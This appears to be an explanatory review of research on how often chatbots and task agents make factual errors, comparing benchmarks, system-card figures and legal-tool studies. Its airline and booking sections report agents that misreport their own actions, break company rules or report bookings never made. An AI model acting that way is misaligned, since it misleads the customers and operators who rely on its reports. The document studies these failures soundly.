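Software that detects an error in a reply is of limited use unless it can also show where the error is. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 1,001 answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. In about half of them, a language model replaced one term with a related but wrong one, such as "RNA" for "DNA". In the rest, it reversed the meaning of a statement. Human annotators kept only changes that were false but plausible.

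GPT-4o located the swapped term in 47% of the answers, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 13%. A selection counted as correct only if it largely matched the error, so marking the whole sentence around it could fail. But about 91% of the wrong selections shared no characters with the real error, and the researchers classed 61% as unrelated to it in meaning. The models often marked a prominent technical term elsewhere in the answer. A model checking a paragraph about *Animal Farm* might similarly mark the prominent name "Napoleon" and miss the error, "Goldstein".

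When the researchers marked the error and asked GPT-4o to replace it with the right term, the model gave the exact term in 28% of cases. Some of its other answers may have been acceptable synonyms, which the researchers counted as wrong.

Wang and colleagues also showed models the true and the altered answer side by side. GPT-4o's F1 score fell to 0.53, from 0.67 when it judged one answer alone. On Scientist QA, a comparison greatly improved detection. The results probably differ because MiniCheck had a profile for each scientist, while GPT-4o had to choose between two plausible answers from memory.

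More recent models do better, though unevenly. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. One of its categories, misattribution, is the same as conflation. In one altered passage, Samsung's televisions run webOS. A Qwen model missed the error at first. When allowed to reason, it found the error because it recalled the two facts needed to correct it: webOS belongs to LG, and Samsung uses Tizen.

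HaluCheck also contains multi-turn records of AI agents planning tasks, calling tools such as search engines and interpreting the results. The detector had to decide whether each record contained an error and, if so, name the first step that went wrong. The researchers inserted errors into half of the records, so guessing would score about 50% at detection. The table gives results for four of the 14 models.

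| Model | Error detected, English passages | Wrong words located, English passages (F1) | Error detected, English agent records | First wrong step found, English | Error detected, Chinese agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.73 | 72% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 0.43 | 72% | 73% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 0.47 | 66% | 72% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 0.24 | 53% | 54% | 50% |

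Qiu and colleagues conclude that the agent records are harder than the passages. This is clearly true for Gemini and for nearly all models in Chinese, where eight of the 14 were within one percentage point of guessing. It is less clear in English, where at least eight models scored higher on the agent records. The tasks also require different skills, since finding an error in a passage takes knowledge of the world, while finding one in an agent's record means comparing each step with earlier ones. For example, if an agent fetches a summary of *Animal Farm* that names Snowball as the exile and then reports that the exile is Goldstein, a detector could catch the mistake without knowing the novel.

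Web search helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct errors in passages, generally more than extra reasoning did. Weaker models gained the most but could still do worse than the best models without search, partly because they made poor use of what they found. Models that made fewer factual errors also tended to be better at locating inserted ones, so a chatbot that confuses Orwell's exiles is probably a poor choice to check its own answer.

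Finding the first wrong turn also matters in ordinary chat, because early errors can lead to more errors later. *DialFork* (2026), a related benchmark, tests whether detectors can find that turn while the conversation is still going on.

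## Error rates in open-ended conversation

A chatbot that is "wrong 5% of the time" might get 5% of its claims wrong, or make a mistake in 5% of its replies or 5% of its conversations. These are very different levels of reliability, and it isn't always clear which one a published figure refers to.

### Claims, replies and conversations

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are false and the errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one error in n claims is:

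P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

| Unit | Number of claims | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A single claim | 1 | 5% |
| A reply | 10 | 40% |
| A conversation of three replies | 30 | 79% |

Errors are seldom independent, because a single confusion, such as naming Goldstein as the exile in *Animal Farm*, can produce several false claims in the same reply. If each reply makes ten claims and 5% of all claims are false, the share of replies containing an error can range from 5%, when every claim in the affected replies is false, to 50%, when no reply contains more than one error.

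The per-claim error rate applies to a student who copies one name from a reply, and the per-reply rate to a teacher who prints a whole plot summary. A chatbot's style also affects the two rates differently. Padding a reply with safe facts, such as who wrote *Animal Farm*, lowers the per-claim rate without removing any errors. Shorter replies lower the per-reply rate, even if the claims are no more accurate.

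### Early open-domain chatbots

Researchers were measuring factual errors in open-domain dialogue before ChatGPT appeared. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues compared chatbots with and without retrieval and found that retrieval reduced hallucination.

Much of this early work relied on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations between paid participants on topics from e-books to toga parties. One speaker in each conversation received passages from Wikipedia to draw on. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether chatbots learn to hallucinate from such conversations. Two linguists compared 200 human replies from each of three collections with the passage the speaker had seen. They then did the same for replies from three models trained on those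 collections. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the passage.

| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA, based on BART | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL, a GPT-2 steered towards the passage | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The models mostly did worse than the people they learned from. CTRL was the exception on Wizard of Wikipedia, though 42% of its replies there were faithful to the passage but didn't fit the conversation, often because the model had copied the text.

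Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the passage didn't support as a hallucination, including true statements and opinions, so these figures are not error rates. If the passage described Snowball's windmill and the speaker replied "He was always my favourite character", that reply would count. More than half of the unsupported human replies in each collection expressed an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience. The results show how often people say things their source doesn't support in friendly conversation, which is a poor habit to teach a model that has to be accurate.

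*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* used a narrower definition in its pilot study. Three annotators judged 200 BART replies on Wizard of Wikipedia topics and found false statements in 24% and irrelevant material in 27%. DoHA, also based on BART, had a rate of 68.5% on the same collection even though it was given the passage. Most of that difference probably comes from what the two groups counted. The pilot also counted confusions of similar knowledge separately, so it is one of the few conversation studies to offer even an approximate rate for conflation.

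### Training against near misses

The same paper introduced MixCL, a training method meant to reduce these confusions. It starts with a correct sentence, such as a statement that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris. The software then finds a related but wrong statement, either by searching Wikipedia or by collecting the model's own mistakes. It replaces "Paris" with a phrase of the same type from the wrong statement, such as "Montreal, Quebec, Canada".

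Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the correct text. MixCL also penalises it for giving a high probability to the substituted words:

penalty for a correct token = −log p

penalty for a substituted token = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token. If the altered sentence put Goldstein in *Animal Farm*, a model that gave "Emmanuel" a probability of 0.75 would incur a penalty of 1.39 at that word. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty would be 0.22.

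Annotators rated 100 replies on topics that appeared in the training conversations and 100 on new topics. On familiar topics, MixCL, which trains the model against wrong facts, raised the share of factually correct replies from 76% for ordinary BART to 89%. On new topics the share rose from 82% to 87%, a difference small enough to be chance. A version of BART that looked up passages scored 89% on familiar topics and 91% on new ones, and human replies scored 98% and 95% respectively. MixCL did about as well as retrieval on familiar topics, and the model could answer several times faster because it didn't have to search for passages.

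Choosing similar wrong facts accounted for roughly half of MixCL's benefit on one measure, the word overlap between a reply and the correct Wikipedia sentence. On familiar topics, the overlap was 22.3 with MixCL, 20.8 when the researchers used random wrong facts instead, and 19.1 without any contrast between right and wrong facts. Overlap is a crude measure of accuracy, but the result is encouraging for efforts to stop models from confusing similar characters, such as Snowball and Goldstein.

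### HalluHard

Chatbots now write much longer and more detailed replies than BART did, and many can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a harder test with 950 opening questions, including 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One medical question asks how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, and one programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of synchronising computers.

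A second language model simulates the user. It generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation contains three replies. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

For law, research and medicine, a judge built on GPT-5 mini checks up to five claims from each reply. For each claim, it searches the web for up to five rounds, opens full pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In programming, where replies rarely cite anything, the judge looks at the whole reply and fails it if any package, import or function call doesn't exist.

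To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and setting | Published average | Programming, replies | Law, claims | Research, claims | Medicine, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
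| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

The published average mixes two units, since the programming column gives a rate per reply and the others give a rate per claim. With programming excluded, web search reduced the failure rate per claim from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2. Even at 30.6%, about 84% of replies with five such claims would contain at least one failure if errors were independent.

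However, a failed claim isn't necessarily false. Under the judge's instructions for law, a correct account of a ruling fails if the citation gives the wrong year. A claim also fails if its source only partly supports it. On more than 120 research claims that two postgraduates also checked, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time about whether the source existed and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

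In the research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Subtracting these figures from the totals in the table gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misdescribed it. That share barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47% without search to 46% with it, but fell from 45% to 23% for Opus.

Fan and colleagues point out that models often can't open PDFs, the format of most papers, and that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT cited more papers. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found the right paper but filled in its contents from memory. Similarly, a chatbot asked about *Animal Farm* could link to a real study guide and still name Goldstein, and the link would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

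### Size, reasoning and subject

Larger models made fewer errors in all four subjects. Within the GPT-5 family, the average error rate was 85.1% for nano, 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the standard model. In programming, GPT-5 made errors in 29% of replies about Python but 62% of replies about Elixir, a far less common language.

Reasoning reduced errors in some models but not others. In law, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

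More reasoning effort also produced longer replies with more citations. In law, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high effort. The judge sampled at most five claims from each reply, so the error rates don't measure the total number of errors in a reply. A model with a lower error rate per claim can still make as many mistakes per reply if its replies are long enough.

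### Later replies

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first reply to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to snowballing, in which early mistakes lead to later ones. On research questions, between about 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply turned up again later, depending on the model.

Repeated references can explain only part of the rise, because around 80% or more of references never reappeared. A false statement could still cause later errors even if its reference never reappeared. The later questions may also have been harder. The model playing the user had instructions to ask something specific that built on the conversation, which pushes the chatbot towards details on which it is less reliable. Asking the third question in a new chat would show how much of the increase comes from earlier errors.

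In programming conversations, by contrast, later replies had fewer errors. These conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model less opportunity to invent code. A conversation about a novel could follow either pattern. Questions get harder if the user moves from the plot of *Animal Farm* to the name of the pub where Mr Jones drinks, and easier if the user returns to a scene they have pasted in.

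### Obscure and invented subjects

High error rates on *HALLUHARD* could mean that models make things up freely, or that the questions require facts the models learned only partially. To distinguish between these explanations, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. The arts and research questions used the same wording for real but obscure items as for invented ones. One question was about *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, by an artist who doesn't exist.

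Models declined to answer more often for the invented items and gave wrong answers more often for the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data often enough to prompt a guess but too rarely to make it reliable. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline.

Snowball is well known enough that most current chatbots should be able to name him, so the result matters more for minor details of famous books. It also complicates the earlier evidence that reasoning makes models less likely to decline to answer. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more questions with reasoning than without, particularly about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite.

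### Rates closer to ordinary chat

*HALLUHARD* covers specialist subjects, requires citations and uses a program in place of a human user. The models it tested are also at least a generation old as of December 2026. Its error rates therefore can't be assumed to apply when people ask ChatGPT about a novel or a recipe.

AI companies have better access to ordinary conversations, and they publish some results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and checked the responses for errors using a grading model with web access.

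| Model | Claims that were false | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's per-reply error rate is about seven times its per-claim rate. Compared with GPT-5.1, it made 47% fewer false claims and gave 34% fewer replies with a major error. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%. If errors were independent, a rate of 5.8% per reply would give a ten-reply conversation about a 45% chance of including a major error.

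OpenAI reports errors in 0.8% of claims made by GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, while *HALLUHARD* reports errors in 46% to 61%. *HALLUHARD*'s harder questions and broader definition of an error must account for some of this gap. OpenAI's figure counts incorrect claims, while *HALLUHARD* also counts claims that the cited source fails to support. OpenAI was also testing its own product, though it had an obvious reason to want realistic prompts.

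A question about the plot of a famous novel is more like OpenAI's prompts, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for such questions. But an average over everything people ask can hide a high error rate on one kind of question. If one question in a thousand required a model to distinguish two similar characters, the model could get all of them wrong and the overall rate would barely change.

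### Flagged conversations and best scores

More recent figures from the companies are harder to interpret. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of published claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It also records a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts. Both figures are relative reductions rather than error rates, so a 37.3% reduction could mean a fall from 1% to about 0.6%, or from 30% to about 19%.

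Flagged conversations also favor the newer model if an older model's mistakes prompted the flags. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same 5%. The second model will look far better on the questions the first missed, although neither is more accurate overall.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the error rates on its safety tests, which the company built from difficult real conversations, don't represent average traffic. Prompts taken from real use are realistic, but they represent typical use only if the sample isn't skewed toward particular kinds of conversation.

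Companies may also choose which setting to report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch post for GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The setting can change the results a good deal, as on *HALLUHARD*'s legal questions, where GPT-5.2's error rate was 25.7% at its best setting and 33.5% at the default.

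Other system-card figures come from fixed sets of questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. On a test of facts that Wikipedia had covered in only one language, it answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly. Like AA-Omniscience, these tests are useful for comparing models, but their designers choose questions that are difficult for models.

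### Independent tests of everyday questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, started its own benchmark in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

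The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. Some presented outdated information, including policies that had since changed, as current. Several also gave one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the United Kingdom, although the four nations have different rules. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent over time.

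The benchmark's main strength is daily repetition, since a test on a single day can't distinguish a chatbot that is always right from one that is right on most days. Its weakness is the small number of subjects. A chatbot that answered every question daily would produce about 1,540 answers in ten weeks, but these would cover only 22 questions.

Chatbots did worse in a separate analysis by Full Fact (2026). When its journalists asked about fake images and false stories circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. The chatbots may have had more trouble because the stories were new, whereas fact-checkers and journalists have been correcting falsehoods about voting and asylum for years.

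The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised a much larger study of news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country tested. News is demanding because the facts change quickly, so assistants should have less trouble with the plot of a novel published in 1945.

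### Where conflation is in these figures

The recent error rates don't separate conflation from other mistakes. The best sources for counts of conflation in conversation are still the pilot study of BART and the work by Das and colleagues on GPT-2, but both models are too old for their percentages to apply now.

Some individual errors look like conflation. ChatGPT told Which?, a British consumer organisation, that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. That rule applies to people who travel on a visa, which British residents don't need. The chatbots in Full Fact's benchmark made a similar mistake when they extended one nation's rule to the whole United Kingdom. But in both cases, the model may have left out a condition without confusing two groups.

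Fan and colleagues give a clearer example from programming, in which the code imports "dataframe" from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. NumPy has no such feature, but pandas, a library that programmers often use alongside it, is built around one called DataFrame. This is the same kind of mistake as putting Goldstein in *Animal Farm*. In another of their examples, the code tries to install "pandas-pro", a package that doesn't exist. *HALLUHARD* sorts these errors by whether they occur in an import or an installation, so its categories don't distinguish a borrowed name from an invented one.

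Researchers could measure conflation by adding a step to an automated judge that already searches the web. For each false claim, the judge would remove the name of the book, person or library and search for what the rest describes. If a chatbot said that the exiled rival blamed for sabotage in *Animal Farm* is Emmanuel Goldstein, the search without the title would find *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If the chatbot had invented a pig, the search would find no source. Dropping the title makes an ordinary claim checker miss this kind of error, but here it would show where the wrong fact came from.

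## Error rates in task-focused systems, and how the two compare

Many people expect task-focused systems to hallucinate less than open-ended chatbots because their jobs are narrower and they often have access to the right text or database. This is hard to test because what counts as an error depends on the system. A document assistant makes an error when it adds a fact that isn't in the document, even if the fact is true. A booking agent can reserve the wrong night without stating anything false. A legal research tool can give the right answer but cite a case that doesn't support it.

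### Answering from a supplied document

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of factual task. In the document task, each prompt contains a text of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as finance, medicine or law. The model must write a long answer, often a summary, using only that text. A response passes only if the text supports every claim in it and it properly addresses the request. An accurate reply fails if it is too vague to be useful.

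Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, 74.2%. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 only 36.2%.

The best model's failure rate of 26% is the share of responses with at least one error, so its error rate per claim could be much lower. If each response made 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 1.5% per claim would produce the same failure rate.

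Some of the failures also come from mistakes by the judges, which were two language models. When Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 human-labelled responses, GPT-5 rejected about 27% of the grounded responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 17%. At those rates, even a model that never departed from its document would score about 78%. The judges also accepted between a third and a half of the ungrounded responses. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model departs from its source.

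Using a document well is a different skill from recalling facts. On closed-book questions, o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same, at 57.1% and 55.8%, but GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as o3 when given documents. A chatbot that recalls *Animal Farm* more accurately than others may therefore not be the best at summarising a chapter of it.

### What a narrow task prevents

Suppose a teacher pastes chapter 6 of *Animal Farm* into a chatbot and asks whom Napoleon blames for the ruined windmill. The chapter names Snowball and never mentions Goldstein, so the model can copy the name instead of recalling it. Software can also flag any name that doesn't appear in the chapter. Hu and colleagues' models likewise seldom confused similar scientists when given both profiles.

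A booking system stores a request as slots, which are fields such as the play, the date and the number of seats. As a further safeguard, it can check a slot against a closed list, which keeps out names from elsewhere but doesn't prevent confusion between two items on the list. If a theatre is staging *Animal Farm* on Friday and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on Saturday, the software can reject any play that isn't in the programme. But it would accept a booking for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on Saturday from a customer who had asked for *Animal Farm*, because that booking is valid.

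The booking agent can also make mistakes that don't arise in a chat about the novel. It might promise a refund the theatre doesn't offer, charge the customer before confirming the price, or report a booking it never made.

### When the database has no answer

Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, tested how booking agents respond to a failed search. They took customers' opening requests from two collections of task dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, which cover services such as hotels, restaurants and transport. They gave these requests to six small open models, each with a database result that was either valid or one of three kinds of failure. The researchers counted a hallucination when the agent gave a result that the database hadn't returned.

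| Database result | Hallucinations, MultiWOZ | Hallucinations, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 0% | 0% |
| No matches | 34.3% | 23.0% |
| Timeout or server error | 39.7% | 29.0% |
| Record from the wrong category | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Average of the three failures | 40.6% | 27.7% |

The last row is calculated from the three above it. The paper gives lower rates for failed searches (30.5% and 20.9%), but those figures closely match the average of all four conditions, including the valid record.

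The models and the type of request stayed the same, so the database result explains the difference. A record from the wrong category, such as a restaurant for a customer who wants a hotel, caused the most trouble. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues suggest that models often use words from the wrong record without detecting the mismatch.

Telling the agents exactly what to do after each kind of failure roughly halved the hallucinations on MultiWOZ and cut them by about 40% on SGD. The absolute rates are less certain because software identified hallucinations by matching patterns in the text. Nine people checked a sample of 60 responses to failed searches and found a false booking or result in only 19% of those from agents without special instructions.

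The researchers also caused every failure deliberately, so these rates don't apply to all bookings. If one search in 50 failed and the agent invented something after 41% of those failures, about 0.8% of its replies would contain invented information.

### Invented rules and skipped steps

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop, with another model playing the customer. The agents had the company's rules in their instructions and could look up and change records. GPT-5 judged the conversations. The table shows how often each type of error occurred in the airline conversations.

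| Error | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated a company rule | 12% | 19% | 51% |
| Misreported data it had looked up | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| Broke a company rule | 16% | 23% | 64% |
| Misreported its own actions | 7% | 4% | 21% |

GPT-5 almost always reported flight and customer data correctly but misstated a rule in about one in eight conversations. This may be because a record usually gives a fact directly, while applying a policy requires finding the right clause and its exceptions. Having the right text available therefore helps less when the text is long and its rules are similar.

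Checking only the final booking would miss many of these errors. GPT-5 completed 60% of the airline tasks, but completed only 44% without an error on any of six measures. The three models left out an average of 0.28 to 0.70 required actions per airline task.

Human reviewers agreed with 89% of a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments. But GPT-5, the judge, also assessed its own conversations, and Cheng and colleagues note that models tend to favour their own output. GPT-5's true error rates could therefore be somewhat higher.

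*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, shows how a misstated rule can harm a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page containing that rule. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show that a language model was at fault.

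Voice systems can also fill a slot correctly and then read the value out wrongly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 customer and staff service scenarios. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the database in exactly the right state, stay faithful to the policy and data, and speak details such as confirmation codes correctly. Systems often passed a scenario on one attempt and failed it on another. The median gap between the share of scenarios passed at least once and the share passed every time was 44 percentage points, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that a system is reliable.

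### Planted errors in procedure

An agent can make a mistake without stating anything false, for example by booking a viewing before asking which flat the customer wants to see. *DialFork*, released in October 2026, tests whether software can detect these procedural errors.

Its researchers had an open model, Gemma 4 31B, play both the customer and the agent in 24 tasks, such as arranging a viewing or a doctor's appointment. This produced 2,134 conversations that followed the prescribed steps. The researchers then replayed each conversation up to one of four points and secretly instructed the agent to go wrong in one of four ways:

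- follow the steps for a different task
- skip, repeat or reorder steps
- pursue a different goal, such as collecting feedback instead of completing a booking
- follow a competing instruction, such as confirming every detail

Each original conversation therefore has 16 faulty versions, and about 94% of the 36,278 conversations contain a planted error. The benchmark's design sets that percentage, so it doesn't measure how often real agents go wrong. Thirty volunteers checked a sample and confirmed the intended error in 91% of its faulty conversations.

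One simple detector learned which steps usually follow one another and flagged unlikely transitions as the conversation progressed. It caught 95% of the faulty conversations and located the start of the error to within about two turns on average, but it also flagged 16% of the correct ones. Five language models that read the finished conversations without being given the prescribed steps caught 72–83% of the faulty ones. When given the steps, Llama 3.3 70B caught 94% but wrongly flagged 21% of the correct conversations.

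False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customer conversations go off course. A detector with the first set of rates would catch 19 of them but also flag about 160 correct ones, so only about one alert in nine would be right. The detector was also trained on simulated conversations much like those in the test, and real customers may be less predictable.

### Legal research tools

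Legal research tools search a specialist database and then write an answer with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools, and GPT-4 without search, on 202 questions. They registered the questions before the main test, so they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals and correct answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

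LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller collection of practical guides, had a rate close to that of Lexis+ AI, but its rate was kept down by incomplete answers, which it gave to 62% of the questions. Among complete answers, the rates were about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and almost half for Ask Practical Law AI.

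Some errors were conflations. Lexis+ AI confused the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court of equity decide related legal issues, with the "clean hands" doctrine, which bars a party who has acted in bad faith. Westlaw presented a company's position as a court's decision. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther, probably because the search matched the name.

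A model that has access to sources can still make these mistakes if it retrieves the wrong one. A legal database contains many similar names and doctrines, as well as overruled decisions, so a search can introduce confusion that wouldn't arise if the model had only the relevant case.

The tests date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since updated its product. Later reports suggest that the problem persists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote court filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a tracker listing 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Neither the anecdotes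 nor the tracker gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report more recent figures in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* for systems they built by combining a search method with a language model. They used 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and 168 about a national civil code. With a keyword search, 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were unsupported or contradicted. Its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of them contained at least one such claim.

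The civil code results are harder to trust. Das and colleagues define a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims, so its error rate should never exceed the ordinary one. Yet for the same GPT-5 system, the stricter measure finds errors in 16.6% of answers and the ordinary measure in 8.3%. The GDPR figures for this system don't have this inconsistency.

### The figures side by side

The table lists results for open-ended and task-focused use, from GPT-5 where possible. The studies may have used different versions or settings of the model.

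| Test | Model or product | Date | Sources available | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like ordinary ChatGPT use (OpenAI) | GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | Unclear | False claims | 1.1% |
| Same prompts | GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | Unclear | Replies with a major error | 7.3% |
| Difficult legal conversations (Fan and colleagues) | GPT-5 thinking | February 2026 | None | Claims with a bad or unsupportive citation | 46.9% |
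| Closed-book questions (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-5 | December 2025 | None | Questions answered wrongly | 31% |
| Search questions (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-5 | December 2025 | Web search | Questions answered wrongly | 13% |
| Document tasks (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-5 | December 2025 | Supplied document | Replies that failed | 30% |
| GDPR questions (Das and colleagues) | GPT-5 with keyword search | August 2026 | Retrieved passages | Unsupported or contradicted claims | 1.5% |
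| Same questions | GPT-5 with keyword search | August 2026 | Retrieved passages | Answers with such a claim | 20% |
| Airline service (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-5 | March 2026 | Company rules and database | Conversations with a misstated rule | 12% |
| Bookings on MultiWOZ (Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues) | Six small open models | June 2026 | Database, working or failed | Replies with an invented result | 0% or 41% |
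| Legal research (Magesh and colleagues) | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw | Spring 2024 | Legal databases | Hallucinated answers | 17%, 33% |

In the table, 30% of GPT-5's document replies failed and 7.3% of its chat replies had a major error, but these rates don't show that it is less reliable with a document than in ordinary chat. OpenAI counted major factual errors, while Cheng and colleagues failed a reply for any unsupported statement or for not properly addressing the request. Comparing other rows would make task-focused systems look far better, since GPT-5's error rate per claim was 1.5% on the GDPR and 46.9% in the difficult legal conversations.

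None of these studies measures open-domain and task-focused systems on a single scale. Cheng and colleagues come closest, because they gave the same models closed-book, search and document tasks. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers was 31% on the closed-book task and 13% on the search task, and the rates for Claude 4.5 Opus were about 55% and 10%. Searching seems to help a great deal, but the two tasks used different questions, which were also selected differently. The researchers kept closed-book questions only if five open models had all failed them, and removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory.

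### When only the sources change

Comparisons that keep the model and the questions the same are more informative. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two search methods on the same GDPR questions. The share of answers containing an unsupported or contradicted claim was 20% with keyword search and 36% with a search that matches passages by meaning. The task was equally narrow in both tests, so narrowness alone can't explain GPT-5's reliability.

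The booking results follow the same pattern, with no hallucinations when the database returned a valid record and many when it failed. Web search has a less consistent effect. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate but not GPT-5.2's.

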